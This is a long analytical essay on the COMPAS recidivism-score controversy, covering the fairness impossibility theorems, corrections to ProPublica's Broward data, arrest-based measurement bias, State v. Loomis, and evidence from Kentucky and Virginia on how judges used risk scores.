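The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in any group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. Ten people with a score of 30% contribute three to the total, and three of them reoffend. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. Averaged over the group, the scores must equal the base rate:

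$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. But if *y* is 60% in both, *x* is 40% in a group with a base rate of 50%, and 27% in a group with a base rate of 40%. People in the first group who don't reoffend have higher scores only because more of their group does. The two values of *x* are equal only if the base rates are equal or if *y* is 100%, which makes *x* zero.

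Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The proof does not depend on how the score is produced, so it applies to a judge who estimates probabilities by instinct as much as to software. *On Fairness and Calibration*, a follow-up by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, showed that one can keep calibration and equalise one kind of error, such as false negatives, but only by degrading some predictions, in effect at random.

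### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that some gap must exist, but not that nobody was at fault for the gap in Broward or that nobody could have reduced it. The size of the gap depends on how well the score predicts. If COMPAS had had a predictive value of 90% and a false negative rate of 10% for both groups, the false positive rates would have been 10.6% and 6.5%, a gap of four points instead of 21. No known recidivism score comes near that accuracy, but the example shows that the Broward gap resulted from weak predictions as well as the base rates. The harm also depends on the consequences of a higher score, which officials can change without changing the score itself.

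The impossibility result also leaves more options than its name suggests. A calibrated score can have equal error rates across groups at a given cut-off if it does not also have to satisfy predictive parity. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, in which 50 and 40 people reoffend. A score flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 35 reoffend, and 46 in the second, of whom 28 reoffend. The false positive and false negative rates are then all 30%. The score is calibrated if it assigns flagged people a 70% risk in the first group and a 61% risk in the second, and assigns equally accurate risks to everyone else. The average scores of people who do not reoffend still differ between the groups, as the theorem requires.

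The equation uses the base rate as an input but does not explain its causes. In Broward, the base rate is the share of defendants who were arrested again. It depends on the police as well as on the defendants, and better treatment or supervision might lower it. A difference in base rates between two groups therefore need not be permanent.

The theorems also give no reason to prefer either measure, because they prove only that the two cannot both be met. Kleinberg and colleagues stated that they were not recommending one. The argument over COMPAS therefore had to move to the drawbacks of each measure and what fairness requires.

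### The cost of equal error rates

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, tried to put a price on equal false positive rates. They treated release before trial as a trade-off between the violent crimes that detention prevents and the harm of detaining people:

$$\text{utility}=\Pr(\text{detained and would have committed a violent crime})-c\times\Pr(\text{detained})$$

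The constant *c* is the number of violent crimes that detaining one person must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. If *c* is 0.2, detaining five people is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one violent crime. A judge who wants the highest utility should therefore detain everyone whose risk is above *c* and release everyone else, whatever their race.

Equalizing false positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each group. If Black defendants have a higher false positive rate than white defendants under a single threshold, the best way to equalize the rates is to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, for example 20% instead of 10% for white defendants. Some Black defendants above the single threshold then go free, and some white defendants below it go to jail.

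Using the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that this would raise violent crime by released defendants by about 7% compared with a single threshold. About 14% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. But they also stressed that a rule that considers only public safety can produce stark racial disparities.

These figures are rough. They depend on the researchers' own risk estimates, which come from arrest records, and on a measure of utility that covers only immediate effects, not what detention does to someone's job or family. In its basic version, the measure also counts every detention as equally harmful. Setting different thresholds for different races would also be explicit disparate treatment, so a court might forbid it even if a legislature thought the tradeoff worthwhile. Still, the figures show that a single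 threshold keeps more Black defendants who are no danger in jail, while separate thresholds expose some people to violence that detention would have prevented.

Two of the researchers, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, raised another objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). A group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed across the whole group, including people far from the threshold whose treatment nobody disputes. Suppose the Broward police had arrested another 1,000 Black people for trivial offences, and all of them had received low scores and were not arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 805 in 1,795 (45%) to 805 in 2,795 (29%). The score would look much fairer by this measure, although the 805 defendants would have the same ratings as before.

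This is a good reason not to read a gap in false positive rates as proof that the score applied a harsher standard to Black defendants. It is a weaker reason to ignore the gap, because a disparate impact does not require a harsher standard. Black defendants who had no new arrest were still rated higher-risk more often than white defendants who had none.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also pointed out that a calibrated score can still discriminate. Suppose that half the defendants in a group have a 20% risk of reoffending and half have a 60% risk, and a score ignores the information that distinguishes them. Everyone gets a score of 40%, and 40% of them reoffend, so the score is calibrated. If judges detain everyone who scores above 30%, they detain the whole group, including the half with a 20% risk, but release people with the same 20% risk in a group with more detailed scores. Northpointe's evidence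 therefore rebuts the charge that the same score meant different things for different races, but it cannot show that the company used the right information.

### What fairness requires

Philosophers and lawyers have asked whether fairness requires any of these measures. The philosopher Brian Hedden gave the best-known argument for calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagined people who each hold a coin with a known bias and stand in one of two rooms. A program reads each coin's bias and predicts heads if the chance of heads is above 50%. It ignores which room a person is in and uses the only relevant fact, so Hedden thought it could not be unfair to anyone.

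Yet the program can fail almost every statistical test. The example below assumes 20 people in each room and the expected number of heads and tails.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 15 with a 60% chance of heads, 5 with 20% | 10 with an 80% chance of heads, 10 with 20% |
| Base rate (heads) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 6/10 = 60% | 2/10 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 2/10 = 20% |
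| Positive predictive value | 9/15 = 60% | 8/10 = 80% |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not apply. The error rates and predictive values still differ, because the coins in the two rooms have different biases. Only calibration holds, because coins with a 60% chance of heads land heads 60% of the time in either room. Hedden concluded that calibration might be a requirement of fairness but that the other measures are not. His argument counts against predictive parity, the measure Northpointe favoured, as well as against ProPublica's.

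Deborah Hellman, a law professor, had defended a version of ProPublica's position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argued that predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, but fairness concerns how the judge should act, which requires weighing one kind of mistake against the other. She proposed comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward, this ratio was 805 to 532 for Black defendants, or about three to two, and 349 to 461 for white defendants, or about three to four. Hellman thought such a difference suggests, but does not prove, that the system gives less weight to sparing innocent people in one group than in the other.

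The coin example undercuts this argument because the ratio is six to one in the first room and one to one in the second, though the program weighs mistakes the same way for everybody. Hellman's measure is more useful as a prompt to look for the cause of a difference than as a test of fairness, which is close to how she presented it.

Hedden's critics have mostly attacked the comparison between coins and people. In *People Are Not Coins* (2022), Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied that a coin's bias belongs to that coin, while a risk score gives a person the reoffending rate of other people who resemble them. Fairness might therefore require measures for risk scores that it does not require for coins. This does seem to limit Hedden's argument. In his example, each person's true chance is known and nobody has a worse coin because of past injustice, but neither can be assumed in a Florida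 jail. The critics still need to explain why uncertainty about individuals should make equal error rates the right standard, since estimating risk badly and distributing errors unequally are different faults.

Recent work has moved away from looking for one correct measure of fairness. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, connected statistical criteria to theories of justice to show the moral choices engineers make when they pick a criterion. He also derived the optimal decisions under various fairness constraints and found cases in which a constraint meant to help made some subgroups significantly worse off. Equalizing false positive rates in Broward can cause such harm if officials do it partly by jailing more low-risk white defendants, without helping the Black defendants still in jail.

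Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argued that someone who cares about several measures should combine them in a weighted sum. The argument adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining different people's preferences. In simplified form, one decides how much each level of accuracy, calibration or error-rate balance is worth, multiplies each value by a weight, and picks the score with the highest total. Kinney illustrated the method with the COMPAS data but left the weights to moral argument. A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one measure make up for a loss on another, so it will not satisfy anyone who believes a fair score must meet a certain standard whatever the gains from breaking it, as Hedden might believe about calibration.

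## Whether the Broward data could support the conclusions

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute used ProPublica's data files, and for three years hardly anyone checked how the reporters had built them. An economist who checked in 2019 found an error that changes several published figures, but not the gap in false positive rates. Other researchers questioned ProPublica's regression, the value of the score, and the use of arrests to measure reoffending.

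### The missing two-year cut-off

ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so the reporters could follow a defendant for two full years only if the score dated from 1 April 2014 or earlier. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had applied this limit only to people with no new arrest.

Suppose a man received his score on 1 October 2014, 18 months before the records end. If he had a new arrest in 2015, ProPublica kept him in the file because he had reoffended within two years. If he had no new arrest, ProPublica dropped him because nobody knew whether he would be arrested in the remaining six months. Each decision looks sensible by itself, but together they mean that all 998 people in the file who were scored after 1 April 2014 are recidivists.

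Barenstein removed the defendants who had a new arrest but were screened too late to be followed for two years. That left 6,216 defendants, of whom 2,253 had a new arrest within two years. The rate was 36.2%, compared with 45.1% in ProPublica's file.

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
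| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The correction cannot change the false positive rate, which covers only people with no new arrest, because it removes none of them. It removes almost a third of the people who did have a new arrest, but this barely changes the false negative rate, because 62% of those removed had a medium or high score, compared with 63% of the recidivists who stayed. The predictive value changes more because it depends on both groups. Across all races, the correction removes 623 people whom the score had flagged correctly and leaves all 1,282 whom it had flagged wrongly, so the share of correct flags falls from 61% to 52%.

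ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The direction of Northpointe's finding also holds, since a medium or high score was still followed by a new arrest more often for Black defendants, but such scores were wrong about half the time. Northpointe used the faulty file without noticing the error, as did Flores and colleagues, whose arrest rates for each score band are too high as a result.

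The correction is harder on ProPublica's later claim that COMPAS overpredicted reoffending by Black defendants and underpredicted it by white ones. In the corrected data, about 32% of white defendants had a medium or high score and 30% had a new arrest, so the underprediction disappears. (For Black defendants the figures are 57% and 43%, a wider gap than before.)

Correcting the data also makes COMPAS's overall accuracy look much less impressive. In the published data, the score was right for 65% of defendants, while predicting no new arrest for anybody would have been right for 55%. In the corrected data, those figures are 66% and 64%. The scores still rank people better than chance does, but as yes-or-no predictions at ProPublica's threshold, they are only slightly more accurate than predicting no new arrest for anybody.

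ProPublica had told Northpointe that its logistic regression included only people with two years of data. Barenstein's finding shows that it also included people with less, so the race coefficient comes from the faulty sample too. The Cox model, which gave the concordance figures, is more reliable because it accounts for how long each person was followed.

### Age and the race coefficient

ProPublica concluded from its regression that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants of similar age and record. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued that the regression had a second problem, which was that the reporters had misjudged how the score uses age.

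Northpointe's guide presents the violence score as a weighted sum, in which each additional year of age should subtract the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this by plotting the lowest raw score at each age, before conversion to ranks. These scores should belong to people with no earlier arrests or other risk factors, so that they differ only by age. The lowest scores form a curve that drops steeply in early adulthood and then flattens, rather than the straight line the guide implies. The researchers estimate that each year takes 0.205 points off the violence score up to about age 22, but only 0.026 points after 48. For the general score, the yearly drop is 0.056 points up to 33 and 0.021 after 50.

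ProPublica sorted defendants into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Its regression therefore treated a man of 26 and a man of 44 as the same age. In an earlier version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reported a median age of 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within the groups, as seems likely, the regression would have attributed some of the effect of youth to race.

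Rudin and colleagues tested how much race mattered once age was properly accounted for. They subtracted the age curve from each COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of their linear model only from 0.573 to 0.562 points, and more flexible models improved about as little. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, beyond age and criminal history.

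The researchers' criticism of the regression is convincing, but their own hypothesis is less secure. Adding race may improve a model's accuracy only slightly even when the racial difference in scores is large enough to matter to defendants. By a rough calculation, if two equally large groups differed by an average of 0.2 points, accounting for that gap would improve the linear model about as much as adding race did. For someone under 33, a gap of that size is equivalent to being nearly four years younger. The researchers also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which are the most likely proxies for race. Without Northpointe's data, nobody can tell how much those items add to Black defendants' scores.

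The 2018 version of the paper also tests a simpler rule, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. The false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and the false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The abstract overstates this result by calling the rule as "unfair" as COMPAS, whose gaps are about twice as large. Still, the result shows that a score based only on age can produce unequal error rates in this county.

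Two Northpointe researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, responded in the same journal that the guide's formula was "clearly informal", written for practitioners, and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the guide prints an equation, and they took the response as a sign that age had indeed been transformed.

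Jackson and Mendoza had a stronger objection about how criminal history was measured. Rudin and colleagues had found that the scores depended surprisingly little on criminal history, but they had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When they recounted using arrests, a clearer relationship began to appear.

### Errors in individual scores

Rudin and colleagues also looked for people with long records and low scores. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. So did a man with nine arrests and an earlier charge of attempted murder, who later faced charges of kidnapping and armed sexual battery. The researchers suspected that somebody had entered the wrong information or left some out. The form has 137 items, so an error rate of 1% would leave more than one mistake on the average form.

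They could not confirm this, because only Northpointe and its customers can recompute a score. Some of these cases may have other explanations. ProPublica attached the wrong record to almost 4% of the scores it checked, and COMPAS can give older people low violence scores by design. Jackson and Mendoza stressed that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring logic, but Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the person being scored does not.

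Mistakes of this kind would make COMPAS less accurate. They would explain the racial gap only if they were more common for one race than the other, or ran in a different direction. Nobody has shown that either was the case.

### Untrained people and a two-variable model

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted any better than people with no training. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real Broward defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. After each answer, the participant learned whether it was right.

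The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Their errors also differed by race. In Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, Dressel said this was because both the software and the participants relied on criminal records, and Black Americans are more likely to have earlier offences on record.

Dressel and Farid also built a simple model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, that performed almost as well as COMPAS. Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has six inputs, not the 137 Dressel and Farid had stated. It said that most of the 137 items assess what help a defendant needs. The correction is fair, but the inputs are themselves summaries of several questions. By Rudin and colleagues' count, the violence score draws on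 up to 26 items.

The company also suspected that the two-variable model looked good only because Dressel and Farid had tested it on the data they used to build it. That risk is serious for a model with many variables but very small for a two-variable model built on thousands of defendants. Finally, equivant read the two models' similar accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works. The similarity does suggest that COMPAS predicts about as well as anyone can from these records, but it gives a county little reason to pay for a secret formula.

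Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made prediction unusually easy. Participants saw only a few of the most useful facts about each defendant and received constant feedback. Nearly half the defendants had reoffended, so it was sensible to guess "yes" about half the time. Judges have a lot of information to sort through, rarely learn how a case turned out, and often have to predict a much less common outcome.

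Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. Participants were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. Their own statistical model, using the same few facts, reached 68%. They then changed the task to predicting violent rearrest, which occurred for only 11% of the defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without, because they overestimated the risk even though they had been told the base rate.

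Predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence would also score 89%, so a better comparison is how well people and models ranked defendants by risk. The researchers tested this with records from two other states and a different risk tool, the LSI-R, and gave participants ten more facts about matters such as work and drinking. In the state with the lower base rate, the half of defendants whom participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, hardly better than the 50% expected from a random half. The half ranked riskiest by the LSI-R included 74%, and the half ranked riskiest by the researchers' own model included 80%.

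Dressel and Farid's result for untrained people holds only in favourable conditions. One of these, a base rate near one half, was partly an accident, because their defendants came from ProPublica's faulty file. Applying the missing cut-off would have moved the base rate much further from one half. The result for the two-variable model is more robust, and Lin and colleagues' models support it. Rudin and colleagues cite several other simple models that predict about as well as complicated ones. One predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

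### Arrests and offences

All these comparisons count a new arrest as reoffending. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, the measured error rates will be wrong for both groups.

In each of two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people, 400 reoffend. A score flags 240 of the reoffenders and 180 of the other 600, so its error rates are the same in both groups. But the police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in Group A and 25% in Group B, regardless of their scores.

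| | Truth, either group | Group A, from arrests | Group B, from arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 400/1,000 = 40% | 300/1,000 = 30% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| False positive rate | 180/600 = 30% | 240/700 = 34% | 360/900 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 160/400 = 40% | 120/300 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 240/420 = 57% | 180/420 = 43% | 60/420 = 14% |

Reoffenders whom the police miss are recorded as not having reoffended, so those the score flagged are counted as false positives. This inflates the false positive rate for both Black and white defendants, and more so for the group in which the police miss a larger share of reoffenders. If Broward's police caught a larger share of Black than of white reoffenders, the true gap in false positive rates could have been wider than the one ProPublica published.

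The false negative rate stays correct here only because the police catch flagged and unflagged reoffenders equally often. In practice, people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are arrested more often, which raises their scores, and they are also more likely to be caught if they reoffend. Suppose the police still arrest 300 people in Group A, but catch 200 of the 240 flagged reoffenders and 100 of the 160 unflagged ones. The measured false negative rate falls to 33% (100 of 300) and the false positive rate to 31% (220 of 700), so the score seems better at spotting reoffenders than it is.

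Unrecorded reoffending distorts predictive values most, which is a problem for Northpointe's defence because it relies on them. In the example, the true predictive value is 57% for both groups, but the recorded values are 43% and 14%. The roughly equal values in Broward could likewise hide a real difference. If the police missed more white reoffenders, then more of the white defendants with high scores reoffended than the records show, and the same score would have overstated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

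Arrest rates are more unequal for some crimes than for others, and the evidence of a disparity is strong for drug offences. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Estimated drug use was spread across most of the city, while the drug crimes in police records were concentrated in poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods. ProPublica counted a new drug arrest as recidivism, so the same pattern in Broward would have inflated the measured base rate for Black defendants relative to that for white defendants.

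Many researchers prefer to count only violent arrests because they think the police pursue violent crime more evenly. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2021 by comparing violent offences reported to the police in 16 states with the arrests that followed. The chance of arrest differed by race, but the size and direction of the difference depended on the type of crime and its circumstances. Violent arrests are therefore not a neutral measure, and no single correction would make them one. The comparison also leaves out crimes that nobody reported.

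Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, add that the same problem affects a score's inputs. They quote the law professor Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. In her experience, the police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, so three past arrests told you little about a Black man but suggested that a white man was really bad news. A score that counts prior arrests gives both men the same number of points.

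Neither the Oakland study nor the one of violent crime covers Broward, and nobody has measured how many offences went undetected there. Some criminologists supplement arrest records with interviews in which people report their own offences, but ProPublica's data include no such interviews. Apart from those that Barenstein corrected, the published figures are sound for arrests, but it is unknown how far they hold for offending.

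### The dataset as a benchmark

Despite these problems, computer scientists made ProPublica's file one of the most widely used datasets in research on algorithmic fairness. A typical paper proposes a new method for fairer prediction, tests it on the Broward data, and reports that it beats earlier methods. Bao and colleagues, a group that included computer scientists, psychologists and a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that the file is appealing because it is free, describes real people, records their race, and comes with a famous news story. Reviewers also expect to see it because earlier papers used it. Authors sometimes add an experiment on a new dataset during the week they have to respond to reviewers.

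Bao and colleagues listed several faults besides the missing cut-off. A pretrial score should predict what happens before the case ends, but ProPublica counted arrests for two years even when the case closed much sooner. People in jail could not be rearrested. If ProPublica left out many high-scoring people for this reason, the remaining scores would cover too narrow a range to test the score properly. The file also lists Hispanic as a race, though official statistics usually record it as an ethnicity.

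Some authors knew so little about the setting that they assumed defendants would want a high-risk rating, because "high risk" is the positive label in the file. Others counted being granted bail as a good result, though many defendants cannot afford it and stay in jail. A method that equalises error rates on these data equalises them only for recorded arrests in one Florida county. Whether anyone would be treated more fairly depends on what judges do with the scores, which the file does not show. Bao and colleagues advised researchers to stop using the data as a general benchmark and to use well-designed simulations if they only need to demonstrate a method.

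Researchers still use the Broward file, though some now use it to study Broward itself. Kinney used it in 2025 to illustrate his weighted sum of fairness measures. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, studied how long it took defendants with the same risk rating to be rearrested. They compared the gap between races with the gaps that appeared when they shuffled the race labels at random. They found no significant gap in the first months after release. Among defendants rated low-risk, a gap became detectable after about nine months, and it remained when they compared only people with the same score from 1 to 10.

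Higher average scores within the low band therefore do not seem to fully explain why low-scoring Black defendants had more new arrests than low-scoring white defendants. The two groups may have begun to diverge before nine months, but the sample may have been too small to show the gap sooner.

Han and colleagues suggested that unequal housing, jobs and social support might be responsible. Unequal policing would fit the data just as well, since the outcome they measured is rearrest. They also wrote that ProPublica found unequal errors "despite similar reoffending rates", but the rates in ProPublica's data were clearly different.

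## What judges and prisons did with risk scores

The Broward file does not show how the scores affected judges' decisions, so researchers looked for that effect elsewhere. Kentucky and Virginia introduced scores statewide on known dates, and a Wisconsin county gave them to judges in a random half of cases. In federal prisons, the score largely determines who can use credits for early release.

### State v. Loomis

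In La Crosse County, Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. They dropped the more serious charges, but the plea deal let the judge consider them at sentencing.

The report prepared for the judge showed that Loomis had high COMPAS scores on all three risk scales: pretrial, general and violent recidivism. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five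 under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using the scores had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, for three reasons. Northpointe kept the formula secret, so he could not check its accuracy. The scores described groups, although he had a right to an individual sentence. And the calculation took his sex into account.

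The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in July 2016. Writing for the court, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, answered the complaint about secrecy by noting that Loomis could see his scores and check the 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 earlier arrests. This is only half an answer. A defendant who can correct a wrong number of arrests still cannot argue that the formula gives arrests too much weight. In a later New York case, *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), an expert witness, Cynthia Rudin, was able to examine COMPAS, but only under strict confidentiality, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) noted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*

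The court agreed that a sentence determined by a score based on group data would raise due process problems, but thought that a judge who also weighed other facts would reach a better-informed individual sentence. It also held that including sex made the scores more accurate. The Broward figures support that point, since women with high scores were rearrested much less often than men with high scores. The two sides in Loomis could not agree on how COMPAS used sex, because the method was secret.

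Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against discrimination by government. A claim based on racial disparity alone would have been difficult, because the US Supreme Court had ruled in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that disproportionate impact "is not the sole touchstone" of unconstitutional discrimination (quoted by Nguyen and colleagues).

The Wisconsin court did require a written warning in every pre-sentence report that includes COMPAS scores. The warning must tell the judge that:

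- Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or determines the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The scores compare defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated them for Wisconsin's population.
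- COMPAS was built for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The third warning is based partly on ProPublica's study, published seven weeks earlier. The warnings give judges reasons for caution but no figures, so a judge cannot tell how much to discount a score.

The limits on use are also hard to apply. Judges may not use a score to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long. They may use it as one factor, though not the deciding one, in judging whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. But a judge who decides that an offender cannot will usually send him to prison. Loomis's judge had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without them, and Bradley accepted that he had given them "little or no weight". The US Supreme Court declined to hear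 the case in 2017.

### Kentucky's recommendations

We cannot check the judge's assurance in Loomis from a single case. The evidence from Kentucky is better because the state changed its rules for everybody at once and kept records of several years of bail decisions.

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version that took effect in March 2011, which has 12 yes-or-no questions and a maximum of 24 points. A new charge while another case is pending adds seven points. A prior failure to appear in court, a prior misdemeanour conviction and the lack of a verified local address held for at least a year add two each. Someone with all four has 13 points, the highest score that counts as moderate risk. One more point, for having no verified means of support, makes that person high risk. Judges saw only the label (low, moderate or high),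 not the points.

In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the risk level. It also recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who could then go home without paying. The potential effect was large because, in the preceding months, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk but judges allowed release without money bail in only 32% of those.

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

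Total releases rose much less, partly because some defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose somewhat under the Kentucky law.

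In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Judges could already see risk levels before the law, and the state didn't change how it calculated them, so a change in decisions would have to come mainly from the new recommendations. Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Before the law, they were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid it, because they had the milder label and fewer of them had felony convictions. Subtracting the old gap from the new one gives an effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% from a base of 16%.

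Some judges had probably ignored the risk levels until the law made them consider them, which would make this estimate too high. Albright estimated that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law, and concluded that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%.

Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. Evidence from elections fits this account. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

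### The racial gap in Kentucky

Kentucky's racial gap in money bail widened even though defendants with the same score got the same recommendation. An earlier version of Albright (2024) analysed 142,089 cases from 2011 to 2013. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail about equally often. The recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 for Black defendants. The difference remained when Albright compared people with identical scores.

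The scores account for part of the overall gap, because more Black defendants were above the cut-off. If judges had followed every recommendation against money bail and set it for everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so about two-thirds of it came from how judges responded to the recommendations.

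Most of the racial gap arose because Black and white defendants tended to come before different judges, not because the same judges followed the advice for white defendants and overrode it for Black ones. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful more than 30% were. Judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded, the racial gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

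An invented example with two judges shows how this works. Each has 100 low-risk defendants and treats Black and white people exactly alike.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Share spared money bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in a mostly white county | 95 | 5 | 80% |
| Judge in a mixed county | 70 | 30 | 50% |
| White defendants spared, both counties | 111 of 165 | | 67% |
| Black defendants spared, both counties | | 19 of 35 | 54% |

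Neither judge treats Black and white defendants differently, but the statewide gap between the two groups is 13 points. This is still a disparate impact for a Black defendant in the mixed county, and comparing each judge's Black and white defendants would not reveal it.

Stevenson had similarly found that racial disparities in release grew after the law, but that the growth disappeared once she accounted for different trends in different parts of the state. The evidence on individual judges is less settled. According to The Intercept, an earlier paper by Albright, from 2019, found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones, and that even the same judge treated the two groups differently. The later analysis does not rule out such a difference, but the difference it found is too small to distinguish from chance. No one knows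 why judges in more mixed counties responded less, though they may have had more experience or faced more competitive elections.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia used scores later in the process, when sentencing people convicted of felonies. The state piloted them in the late 1990s and adopted them statewide in 2002, explicitly to reduce its prison population, according to the American Constitution Society. Judges received a score for each eligible nonviolent offender. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of prison, which the judge was free to ignore.

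In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the change. The scores led judges to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. These effects roughly cancelled out, so imprisonment did not clearly fall. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seem to have used the scores less over time.

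Much of the shortfall came from disagreement about age. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raised a defendant's risk score in Virginia and counted toward prison. Judges have long been lenient to young defendants because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old, and they remained lenient when the scores were high. Preventing crime is only one purpose of a sentence, as the Wisconsin court had stressed in Loomis. Sparing a high-risk teenager looks like a mistake for that purpose, but the judge may have predicted the risk correctly and been lenient because the teenager was less to blame.

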